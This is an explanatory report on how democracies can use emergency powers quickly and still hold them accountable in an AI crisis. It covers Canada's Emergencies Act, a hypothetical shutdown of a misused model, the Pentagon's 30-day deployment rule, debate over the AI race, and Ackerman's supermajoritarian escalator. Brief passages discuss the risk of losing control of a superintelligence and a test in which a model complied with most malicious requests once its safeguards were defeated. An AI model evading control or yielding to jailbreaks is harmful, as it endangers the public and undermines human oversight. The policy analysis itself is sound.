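# Emergency Government in a Technological Crisis: Can Democracies Act Fast and Stay Accountable?

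## What emergency government is and what would make it legitimate

Emergency government is government by emergency powers, which a government holds only while an emergency lasts or which let it skip steps the law normally requires. A cabinet that rules by decree after an earthquake uses such powers, and so does a health minister who closes schools without waiting for a vote. Many countries activate these powers by formally declaring a state of emergency, which usually moves authority from the legislature and the courts to the executive. The government may then be able to suspend some rights, set aside some checks on central power and delay elections, according to *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on constitutions.

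Some 90 percent of constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024). They call the parts of a constitution that set out who may declare an emergency, when, and with what powers the "emergency constitution". Their *Introduction* (2024) to the same book reports that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019, and that 99 were in one simultaneously at the beginning of May 2020, during the Covid pandemic. Emergency provisions give governments room to manoeuvre and let them react much faster, but they also let the executive temporarily ignore other parts of the constitution, which makes them highly prone to misuse.

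That count leaves out ordinary statutes, which support a good deal of emergency government. Germany managed Covid under its infection protection act. Regional governments restricted daily life, sometimes by ministerial decree, and courts occasionally ruled against them. Astrid Séville, in a forum by Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021), *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, describes this as a case of law holding up well under strain. For technology, statutes probably matter more than constitutions, because an order to a software company is more likely to rest on a security or trade law than on a constitutional clause written for invasion or flood. Heupel and colleagues describe emergency politics as partly a practice, breaking rules for a supposedly limited time, and partly a way of justifying that practice. They warn that authorities sometimes exploit or construct the emergency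 they cite.

A technological crisis is a situation in which a technology threatens serious harm sooner than ordinary lawmaking can respond. California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets a legal threshold for serious harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. There is no similar threshold for how soon the harm must come, because that depends on the legislature as much as on the technology. A parliament that can pass a bill in two days will face fewer technological crises than one that needs eight months, even if both countries have the same technology.

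The technology in question is often a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models qualify keeps changing, but a statute needs a fixed definition. California's covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later retraining, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The threshold measures how much computing went into a model, which is at best a proxy for danger. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may in future pose catastrophic risks too.

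### Authorisation, procedure and results

A decision has democratic legitimacy when even citizens who disagree with it have reason to accept it because of who authorised it, how it was made and what it achieves. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) looked for arguments that could morally oblige people to obey a binding decision even when it goes against their preferences, and found two in Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Government "by the people" means that decisions originate in what citizens want. Political scientists call this input legitimacy, and this report calls it authorisation. Government "for the people" means that decisions serve the common interest and deal with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. This is output legitimacy, or good results.

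Scharpf's "output" legitimacy also covers what governments must not do, so it includes constitutional rights and independent courts. Vivien Schmidt put much of the machinery of government into a separate category, which Schmidt (2010), *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls "throughput" legitimacy. It concerns whether the process between the public's demands and the final policy is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation. The separate category is useful for emergencies because a hurried government gives up fair procedure first, usually on the promise of better results.

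Scholars often assume that one source of legitimacy can offset another, so that good results make up for a lack of participation and citizens forgive bad results from a policy they approved. Procedure works differently, according to *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019). Even the best procedure cannot make up for bad results or missing participation, but bad procedure can cast doubt on both the results and the participation.

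An emergency order depends heavily on its results for legitimacy, because voters have given it little authorisation. At most, they elected the people who wrote a general power into law, and they had no say in this particular use of it. But the results of a preventive order are hard to see. If a minister switches off an AI model and no attack follows, outsiders cannot tell whether the order stopped an attack or nobody was planning one. Schmidt and Wood call procedure indispensable where results are indeterminate in the short term. They had the European Union's many-layered administration in mind, but the condition fits a preventive shutdown at least as well. Citizens who cannot judge such an order by its effects can still ask whether someone independent saw the evidence.

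### Accountability, before and after

Accountability, as Bovens (2007) defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relationship between an "actor", here a decision-maker, and a "forum". The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences need only be possible, so a minister who survives a hostile vote has still been held to account. Publishing documents is not enough, because it does not guarantee that any particular body will examine them.

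On this definition, accountability concerns what officials have already done. Many checks on emergency power, such as orders, laws and budgets, are instead what Bovens calls control, because they steer officials without requiring them to justify their actions. It helps to sort the checks by when they apply.

Checks made before a decision are mostly a form of control. A statute may limit what a minister can order, or require a second signature. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has urged states to use *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) to assess themselves before they adopt emergency measures. The checklist, from the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, the Venice Commission, starts from the position that independent courts should be able to review what the executive does.

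Checks during an emergency apply both to what the government has done and to what it may do next. The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* has several. Within seven sitting days, ministers must put their reasons and a motion to confirm the declaration before both Houses of Parliament. Either House can end the emergency by voting the motion down. Later, twenty members of the Commons or ten senators can force a new vote, and a joint committee must report at least every sixty days. Canada's February 2022 emergency lasted from the 14th to the 23rd, according to openparliament.ca, and the Commons confirmed it on the 21st by 185 votes to 151, according to Courthouse Libraries BC.

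Once the emergency is over, the same Act requires the government to open an inquiry within 60 days and present the report to Parliament within 360. Review after the fact means that a court, legislature or inquiry examines a decision once it has taken effect, so it includes the vote on day seven as well as the report a year later. Such review can also influence the original decision because, as Bovens points out, officials who expect hard questions tend to adjust their conduct in advance. Presumably they do so only if they believe somebody will find out what they did.

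### Four stages of speed

Speed in a crisis includes noticing the danger, deciding what to do, acting on the decision, and correcting mistakes. A government can be fast at one of these and slow at another.

Officials need information to notice an emergency, and with AI, the developers hold most of it. California now requires certain developers to report critical safety incidents and to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These reports let officials start debating a response earlier, though they don't shorten the debate itself.

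Emergency powers shorten the deciding stage most, because one signature replaces a vote. The time needed to carry out the decision then depends on who has the means to do it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in hours, but if thousands of people have downloaded copies, an order to the company may achieve very little. Correcting a bad decision requires people who can tell the government without fear that it is wrong, and an institution that can make it listen.

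Authoritarian speed is the claimed ability of states without independent courts, legislatures or press to decide and act faster than democracies. The claim concerns the two middle stages. In *The 30-Day problem*, a short 2026 essay, Lorna Enow imagines China's government choosing a new AI model for its surveillance system on a Monday and running it nationwide by Friday. Enow also writes that false positives from China's Covid-tracking apps trapped millions of people in lockdowns, and that such failures compound where nobody can effectively challenge them. Enow is a master's student and offers no data for either point, so the essay only illustrates how quick action and slow correction can go together.

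### Five questions and an invented case

Five questions will do for judging any emergency measure:

1. Who declares the emergency?
2. On what evidence?
3. For how long?
4. Who can end it?
5. Who can later find out what was done?

These questions overlap with six that Bjørnskov and Voigt use to compare constitutions. Theirs include which conditions, such as war or natural disaster, permit a declaration. The narrower question about evidence is whether the facts in a particular case met the condition, and who besides the government has seen them. According to provisions published by the Government of Canada, a Canadian declaration of a public welfare emergency must state the facts that constitute the emergency and the measures the government expects to need. The declaration lapses after 90 days unless the government renews it. A provision that ends a power on a fixed date unless it is renewed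 is called a sunset clause.

The fifth question is the easiest to neglect, particularly when the evidence is secret. Canada addresses it by sending orders that the government exempts from publication to the joint committee within two days. The committee's members swear an oath of secrecy, consider the orders in private, and can revoke or amend them within thirty days.

In a hypothetical country, the law lets the minister for technology order any AI model offline for up to 90 days if delay would risk serious harm. The legislature must vote on the order within a week, and the developer may challenge it in court. Intruders have been using a frontier model to find flaws in the software that runs the electricity grid. The security agency takes three weeks to work out what is happening, then warns the minister, who signs an order within the hour.

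| Time | What happens | Who can hold the minister to account |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The minister orders the model offline | The press, if the order is public |
| Hour 6 | The developer switches the model off | The press, as before |
| Day 7 | The legislature votes to keep the order in force | The legislature: political accountability |
| Day 12 | The power companies finish repairing the flaws | The legislature, if it returns to the matter |
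| Day 30 | A court rules that the order was lawful at first but should have ended on day 12 | The court: legal accountability |

At hour 0 the minister is subject to plenty of control but almost no accountability. The statute limits what the minister can do, and the prospect of a vote may encourage care, but no official body has yet questioned the minister. Reporters can, and Bovens counts the media among the informal forums of political accountability, but they could not ask about an order that was kept secret.

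The vote on day 7 brings political accountability. Members can question the minister, reject the order or call for a resignation. The vote also supplies some of the missing authorisation, because elected representatives have now approved this particular shutdown. Its value depends on the evidence members see. If they see only a two-page summary from the minister's own department, they have little to test the minister's account of the danger against, and a loyal majority might not test it even with better evidence.

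On day 30 the court applies a legal standard, so its judgement depends less on party loyalty but is also narrower. It can decide whether the law permitted the order, but it may not be able to consider whether the order was wise or whether a milder one would have been enough. The ruling also comes 18 days after the danger passed. Hospitals and businesses that relied on the model went without it for those 18 days, and the ruling cannot undo that.

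This government took three weeks to notice the problem, under an hour to decide, six hours to carry out the order and 18 days to correct its mistake. The vote delayed nothing, so it would be wrong to blame the legislature for the slowness.

The answers to the five questions are mixed. The minister who declares the emergency also exercises the power, on evidence from an agency that few outsiders can check. The law sets a 90-day limit, but that would have allowed another two months of needless shutdown. The minister, the legislature and the court can each end the order, though none of them did so on day 12, when it should have ended. The law is weakest on the fifth question. Neither the vote nor the court case concerned the three weeks in which the agency missed the intrusions, and those weeks may have done the most damage. Examining them would require an inspector or auditor, which Bovens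 calls administrative accountability, or an inquiry on the Canadian model. Even then, so many analysts and managers contributed to the delay that it is hard to say who should answer for it, a difficulty known as the problem of "many hands".

If the law had required the legislature to vote first, the minister would have had authorisation from the start, but the intruders would have kept access to the model for up to seven more days.

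## The case that democracies must move at wartime speed

In the invented case, a vote before the shutdown would have given the intruders up to seven more days. The argument for wartime speed adds a rival state that also gains from the delay. It has four premises:

1. A lead in AI may be decisive.
2. Rival states decide without independent courts or legislatures.
3. Ordinary democratic procedure can use up the lead.
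4. Losing the lead to an autocracy would harm self-government more than shortening the procedure would.

Advocates conclude that democracies should shorten their procedures while the competition lasts. Their argument requires only a serious chance that a lead will prove decisive, if a country that fell behind could never recover. It also requires the lead to be short, because a country ten years ahead would have time for full hearings.

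Alexander Hamilton made the general case for a fast executive in 1788. In Federalist No. 70, a defense of the draft US Constitution, he called energy in the executive "a leading character in the definition of good government", necessary both to resist foreign attack and to administer the laws steadily. He wanted a single president because one person can act with more decision, secrecy and dispatch than a group, and is easier to hold responsible than the members of a council, who can hide behind one another. His argument for decisive action supports modern advocates of speed. But Hamilton also thought that quick decisions in a legislature do harm more often than good, because disagreement there makes members more careful. The essay therefore supports letting a president act quickly under laws that Congress has debated slowly much more than it supports skipping the debate.

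### The argument applied to AI

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was an early advocate of this view. He argued in Project Syndicate in 2021 that China was using AI to create a new form of authoritarianism, and that democracies had to unite to defend their values and strategic interests. He said the countries that adopted AI successfully would set the rules for the coming century.

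Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a similar case in the 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, Siddarth's (2023) review of the book, quotes Scharre's warning of "a creeping tide of techno-authoritarianism" if democracies fail to lead in AI together. Scharre wants more speed mostly in military procurement, which start-ups struggle to get through.

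In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he expected superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task, to give its owner "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote that claim in *The Manhattan Trap* and argue against the race Aschenbrenner recommends. Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make AI safer, because a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead and use the time to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and also disagree with it.

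Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made this case more recently in its paper *2028* (2026). Authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove that limit. It also expects governments to be able to field new military capabilities in "weeks, not years". Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

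Anthropic wants democracies to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI by 2028, though it cautions that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. It asks for tighter export controls on chips, action against distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) and support for exports of American AI. Anthropic would gain commercially from all three. None requires the government to skip a vote or a court case, and clarifying that distillation attacks are illegal would need legislation. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its view.

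### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has gone further. In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, the department said that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026), and the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff to approach risk tradeoffs and other subjective questions "as if we were at war".

In the best-known instruction, Hegseth directed the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree with AI companies on a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The ability to meet this schedule becomes a primary criterion when the department buys models. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that new models "must" reach the troops within 30 days, which is a little stronger than the original. Under the instruction, the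 department must be able to deploy a model by day 30, but presumably it could still decline to.

Hegseth also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". The obstacles he wants removed include policies on data sharing, security approval of software, testing, certification, contracting and hiring. The board can't override an act of Congress, but it can waive the department's own rules, which probably make up much of the testing regime.

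Most of this is not emergency power as defined here. Hegseth has declared no emergency and claims no right to break a statute. But there are still some weaknesses under the five questions. The secretary decides that wartime habits apply, and he cites a general "race" rather than a particular threat. The memorandum sets no end date, and Hegseth expects the race to continue "for the foreseeable future". Monthly progress reports go to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research, who are in the same department. Congress can ask for the reports and cut the budget, but the strategy does not require anyone to tell Congress which rules the board has waived.

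The strategy also shifts the burden of justification to officials who refuse the digital office's requests for data. They must explain a refusal within seven days, while the office's monthly reports focus on how fast it deploys AI. Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for whether a system pursues the goals its designers intend, and the memorandum contains no other definition. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must also permit "any lawful use", a demand central to the department's later dispute with Anthropic.

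### How long is the lead?

Thirty days matter far more when the lead is two months than when it is five years. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

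News reports differ on whether China is catching up in AI. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that China could lag by up to nine months.

The Next Web (2026) reports a much smaller gap, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and says it had "collapsed to 2.7%" by March. This figure appears to be the 39-point difference between the leading American and Chinese models on a popular leaderboard, divided by the Chinese model's score of 1,464. The leaderboard scores models by which of two answers people prefer, on a scale like the one used for chess players. The zero point of that scale is arbitrary, so a percentage of the score means little. On the usual formula, a 39-point lead implies that people prefer the American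 model about 56 percent of the time. That is a modest advantage in everyday conversation, and it is probably a weaker guide to ability in hacking or weapons research than CAISI's tests are.

A gap of six to nine months seems a fair estimate for late 2026. But CAISI compares publicly released models, and companies may hold back stronger ones, so the gap between laboratories could be wider or narrower.

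### What reviews would cost

Suppose a democracy's best models are 180 days ahead of its rival's. Before the government may use a new model, four offices must check it, one each for cybersecurity, weapons risks, privacy and reliability. Each check takes 30 days. The rival uses its own models on the day they appear.

| Arrangement | Delay | Share of the lead | Lead remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 30 days | 17% | 150 days |
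| Four reviews in sequence | 120 days | 67% | 60 days |
| Four reviews in parallel | 30 days | 17% | 150 days |
| Four in parallel, then a 15-day repair and a full repeat | 75 days | 42% | 105 days |

Six reviews would use up the whole lead if run in sequence, but would take no longer than one if run in parallel. So procedure can use up the lead under some arrangements but not others, even when the amount of checking is the same. A drawback of parallel reviews is that if the cybersecurity office finds a fault on day 30 and the developer changes the model, the other three offices will have just approved an outdated version. The last row of the table allows for this, and even then the delay is well short of 120 days.

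The effect of a review also depends on whether the developer keeps working during it. If it does, a 30-day review makes every model a month late, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next. If the developer has to stop, the delays add up. A company that spent 90 days building each model and then 30 days waiting would lose its entire lead after six models, or about two years, to a rival that worked at the same pace and never waited.

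In this example, the rival adopts a model immediately, but real autocracies may need time too. If this one took 60 days, the democracy would regain 60 days of advantage.

Lengthening the lead may help more than shortening the reviews. Abolishing all four sequential reviews would save 120 days, while a lead of twelve months, the low end of Anthropic's target, would add 180. The American Mind's *How America Can Get the Edge in AI*, a 2025 opinion piece from a conservative publication, recommends a similar strategy of relying on America's advantage in computing power. It grants that China can direct the use of AI at a speed the United States cannot match "without betraying its democratic character". Enow would change the procedure. Elected representatives would still set its limits through broad rules made in advance, and standing expert bodies would decide individual cases quickly, subject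 to audit afterwards.

### Deploying faster and stopping faster

The need for speed can also justify a government power to stop a dangerous release, like the minister's in the invented case. The Strategist's *How to win the artificial general intelligence race and not end humanity*, an Australian article from late 2023, argued that democracies should maintain as large a lead as possible and pass laws that let regulators pause or shut down exceptionally risky projects. Anthropic likewise pairs its paper on China with proposals for how governments should address catastrophic risks, and complains that the policymaking process "was built for a slower world".

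Faster deployment and a power to stop releases have different justifications. Faster deployment makes sense mainly because a rival is close behind, but even a country with no rivals might want the power to stop releases, since it makes sense in any technological crisis. Competition is a reason to use that power sparingly, because each day a useful model stays off the market reduces the lead. Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to allow for such delays would reconcile the two policies, provided the government is willing to give up the lead it has gained.

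The Pentagon's strategy and a power to stop AI releases also expose citizens to different abuses. The strategy loosens checks on what the government itself does with AI. The power to stop releases gives ministers leverage over private companies, and a minister might use it against a model that embarrasses the government. Courts would need to protect against both, but they may never hear of a decision made under the strategy, while a company whose release is blocked has a strong reason to sue.

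The effect of a stop order depends on who else can supply the same capability. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. So an order against one closed model may allow only about four months for repairs, unless the government can also restrain the other models. That could still be plenty of time for a power company with a list of flaws to fix.

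### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence count against racing. They grant that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this.

A race to superintelligence could cause conflict before anyone wins it. To be decisive against a nuclear power, superintelligence would have to undermine that country's ability to retaliate. A rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack the leader's data centres first, perhaps with conventional weapons or cyberattacks, or to steal the model. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not do so. It might not understand what is at stake, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to race against it. The leader might keep the project secret, which they think unlikely at the scale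 required. Or the rival might believe that it can still win, but then the race is too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

A decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden jump leaves the least time to learn how to control the system, and competition tempts governments to move money from that work into building faster.

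Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then yields 10*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9. Imperfect inspections could give a government that much confidence.

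Advocates of racing would dispute the payoffs. A government that trusted its own engineers to control a superintelligence might value winning alone at 15 instead of 2. Racing would then be its best choice whatever the rival did, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Even a less confident government might race. Katzke and Futerman themselves imagine a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead.

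So a lot depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because data centres are large and visible, though they admit that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could make checking harder. Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but they expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research, which could help even if arms control fails.

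Anthropic responds to the worry about safety by arguing that a race is dangerous when it is close. If Chinese laboratories were only a few months behind, companies would feel pressure to skip tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures give some reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but they do not show that the leader would use its extra months for safety.

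Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because they see little concern about alignment in the current US administration. Hegseth's remark about accepting "imperfect alignment" supports their view, although he was talking about deploying existing models, not superintelligence. They also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials afraid of losing might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". Schmidt had been an early advocate of competing with China.

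Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing to superintelligence at all. They endorse Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked actors have constructed and promoted almost all of that story, and they fear that repeating it will make it come true. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. That spending shows that China wants to be a leading AI power, but not that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

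Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that these objections do not apply to the 30-day rule, which covers models already on the market. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But the reply weakens the original argument. If AI's advantages arrive gradually and spread between countries, falling a few months behind is unlikely to be decisive, and a 30-day review does little harm. If they arrive suddenly and are decisive, the race brings the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe. The case for speed is strongest in between, for capabilities such as finding software flaws, where a few months' head start lets defenders repair their systems first and gives a nuclear rival no obvious reason to go to war.

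### Would the winner stay democratic?

Those who argue for speed weigh defeat by an autocracy against the loss of some democratic procedures, and they assume that a democracy that wins will remain a democracy. Katzke and Futerman are not confident that it will, because whoever controlled a system capable of defeating foreign armies could also overpower the rest of their own country. A company, a project leader or a part of the security establishment with that control could stage a coup far more easily. A race adds to the danger because the work proceeds quickly and in secret, without public input.

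Scharre argues that American and European decisions about AI have a legitimacy that Chinese ones lack, because citizens get a vote. Siddarth objects that the public has few ways to weigh the risks and benefits of bringing today's AI into its institutions.

The checks in the US Constitution work only if Congress and the courts have information and time, and in a secret race they would have little of either. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, which hoped to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers". A better argument for wanting a democracy to win is that a one-party state has few checks on power to begin with, although a democracy might lose its own. Free elections and independent courts at least give citizens some chance of keeping control, and foreigners might also prefer their chances under such a government.

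That is a reasonable ground for preferring that a democracy lead, but a weaker one for removing its checks, because those checks are the reason for the preference. Anthropic's point about human enforcers also applies within democracies, because an elected president with automated police would no longer need officers who might refuse an illegal order. The comparison can justify running reviews in parallel or granting a power with a sunset clause, since both leave the checks largely in place. It is a much weaker justification for the Barrier Removal Board's waivers, which Hegseth has tied to a race with no foreseeable end.

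## The case that law can bind emergency power

The argument for speed is compatible with emergency powers that expire, and the Roman Republic used such a power for about three hundred years. In a crisis the Senate could propose that the two consuls, who governed for one-year terms, appoint a dictator. No consul could appoint himself, so the consuls had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator commanded the army and had the power of life and death. But he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or launch an offensive war. His term lasted six months at most, and nobody could renew it. Rome had about ninety dictators in this period and none of them broke the six-month rule, according to Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which proposes a modern system of limits.

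Sulla and Julius Caesar revived the title of dictator in the first century BC, after a gap of more than a hundred years, and held it without the old limits. Both had armies that obeyed them rather than the Senate. The six-month limit seems to have worked only while a dictator who broke it could expect other Romans to stop him.

### Rossiter's conditions

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter began with Rome, then studied how Germany, France, Britain and the United States had governed through wars, depressions and revolts. He concluded that a government must be able to resort to dictatorship to survive a threat to the nation's existence. By constitutional dictatorship he meant a temporary concentration of power intended to restore the normal constitution.

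Rossiter set eleven conditions for using emergency power, mostly about how it begins and ends. A government should use such power only when it is indispensable to saving the constitutional order. The people who hold the power should not decide when it starts or stops, and they should have to plan for its end from the beginning. While it lasts, officials should follow legal forms, change no more than the crisis demands and remain answerable for everything they do. Their measures should not be permanent, and afterwards the country should return as completely as possible to its earlier state. Rossiter didn't expect a complete return, because every constitutional government he knew of had come out of an emergency with some lasting increase in state power.

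The hypothetical minister who switched off the AI model would fail the condition about who decides, because the minister both declares the emergency and uses the power.

Even if emergency powers have lasting effects, denying them to a government may lead it to break the law in a crisis. Hamilton told the Philadelphia convention, "Establish a weak government and you must at times overleap the bounds", and gave Rome's dictators as his example. The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule calls this the "Publius Paradox", after the pen name on the Federalist essays. *Vermeule on the Publius Paradox* (2018), a post on the Legal History Blog, quotes his summary that a government bound too tightly by a constitution will throw off the bonds altogether when circumstances seem to warrant it. The paradox is an argument for legal limits that a frightened government can work within.

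### Constitution or statute

Emergency powers can come from the constitution or from ordinary legislation. Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, call these the neo-Roman and legislative models. In the legislative model, as Bjørnskov and Voigt summarise it, the legislature that grants the powers is expected to monitor their use, investigate abuses, and extend or suspend the powers as the emergency develops.

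Article 16 of the French constitution is an extreme example of emergency powers granted by a constitution. The president may take whatever measures the circumstances require, and alone decides whether an emergency exists and how long it lasts. Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used it, in 1961, against a military revolt in Algeria. Ackerman considers that an appropriate response, but de Gaulle kept the powers for months after the revolt collapsed.

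Canada's Emergencies Act limits emergency power by setting a separate time limit for each of four types of emergency. A declaration about a threat to public order, such as terrorism, lapses after 30 days, and one about war after 120, unless Parliament renews it. A legislature can revise such a law as it learns more, which matters for a technology that changes every few months. But a later majority can also loosen the law, and will probably want to during a crisis.

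### Ackerman's escalator

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, feared a cycle in which each terrorist attack produces repressive laws, the laws fail to prevent the next attack, and politicians pass harsher ones. He argued that terrorists might kill hundreds of thousands of people but could not replace the American government. He thought the larger constitutional danger was a government that would be too strong in the long run.

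Ackerman would give the government strong powers quickly and make them steadily harder to keep. The main power would be preventive detention, which means holding suspects without the evidence the law normally requires. The executive could act alone for a week if the legislature is sitting, and for two weeks at most if it is not. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60 percent of the vote, the two months after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent. Ackerman calls this the "supermajoritarian escalator."

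The table applies it to a chamber of 100 members who all vote, with a first authorised period of two months.

| Period | Votes needed to continue | Votes that can end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| First week | None; the executive acts alone | No vote yet |
| Next two months | 51 | 50 |
| Following two months | 60 | 41 |
| Two months after that | 70 | 31 |
| Each further two months | 80 | 21 |

In a 100-seat legislature, 41 members can block the first renewal, which needs 60 percent. Blocking takes 31 members when the threshold rises to 70 percent, and 21 when it rises to 80. A governing party with 62 seats could keep the emergency going on its own for about four months. It would then need eight votes from other parties, and eighteen two months later.

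Canada's House of Commons confirmed the 2022 emergency with 55 percent of the vote. Under Ackerman's proposal, that would have been enough at the first vote, but the next vote requires a larger majority, so the emergency would have ended then if every member had voted the same way again.

The effect of these percentages depends on whether they refer to all members or only to those voting. If ten of the 100 members are absent and only votes cast count, 54 votes meet the 60-percent requirement and 37 opposing votes prevent it from being met. If all members count, every absence helps the side that wants to end the emergency.

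Ackerman gives three reasons for the rising threshold. Six months of detention disrupts a life far more than a week does, so he thinks longer detention needs stronger justification. A minority veto makes it harder for a governing party to campaign as the nation's saviour. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes also has reason to use the powers with restraint from the start.

The escalator also gives cautious legislators a chance to change sides. In the first weeks they can vote for the emergency to show they take terrorism seriously. Months later they can say they have supported the president twice and that is enough. Ackerman imagines such a vote going 79 to 21, which ends the emergency.

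To judge whether 21 percent of a real legislature would ever vote to block a renewal, Ackerman consulted a scorecard from the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, for the Congress that sat on September 11. On 15 civil liberties issues, 115 members of the House of Representatives had sided with the group at least 80 percent of the time. In a full House of 435, 88 votes would be enough to block a renewal that needs 80 percent support. But the same Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, by overwhelming margins soon after the attacks, so members' usual records may be a poor guide to how they vote when they are afraid.

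The escalator would achieve little if the government could declare a new emergency the day after losing a vote. Ackerman therefore proposes in a footnote that the threshold for a new declaration start where the previous threshold ended, at 80 percent for example, and fall every two months on the same schedule by which it rose.

The escalator is meant to improve on rules like those in Poland and South Africa. Poland's president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and the lower house can extend it once, for 60 more. The emergency must then end even if the crisis continues, which Ackerman considers an invitation to lawlessness. South Africa allows 21 days at first and then an extension of up to three months by simple majority, but requires 60 percent for every further extension. Ackerman calls this the first such escalator in any constitution, though he thinks the required majority should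 rise above 60 percent. When he wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent, and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party's votes.

American law is nearly the reverse of Ackerman's escalator. A president can renew a national emergency every year by publishing a notice, and Congress can end one over the president's veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. That takes 67 senators when all 100 are present, whereas under Ackerman's proposal 21 would eventually be enough to block an extension.

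### Who sees the evidence, and who pays

A government that needs the opposition's votes has an even stronger motive to hide its mistakes. Ackerman therefore wants opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. They would also nominate three candidates for chair, and the majority would choose the one it finds least offensive. In a system like the American one, "opposition" would mean the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls Congress.

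The executive would have to give these committees full and immediate access to its documents, and the committees would decide how much to pass on. They would report to the whole legislature before each renewal, in secret session if necessary. After the emergency ended, the opposition would lead an inquiry into how the government had handled it and publish a report within a year. Under these rules, the members voting on day seven of the invented shutdown would have seen more than a summary from the minister's department. Opposition members would also have had a political reason to ask why the security agency took three weeks to notice the intruders.

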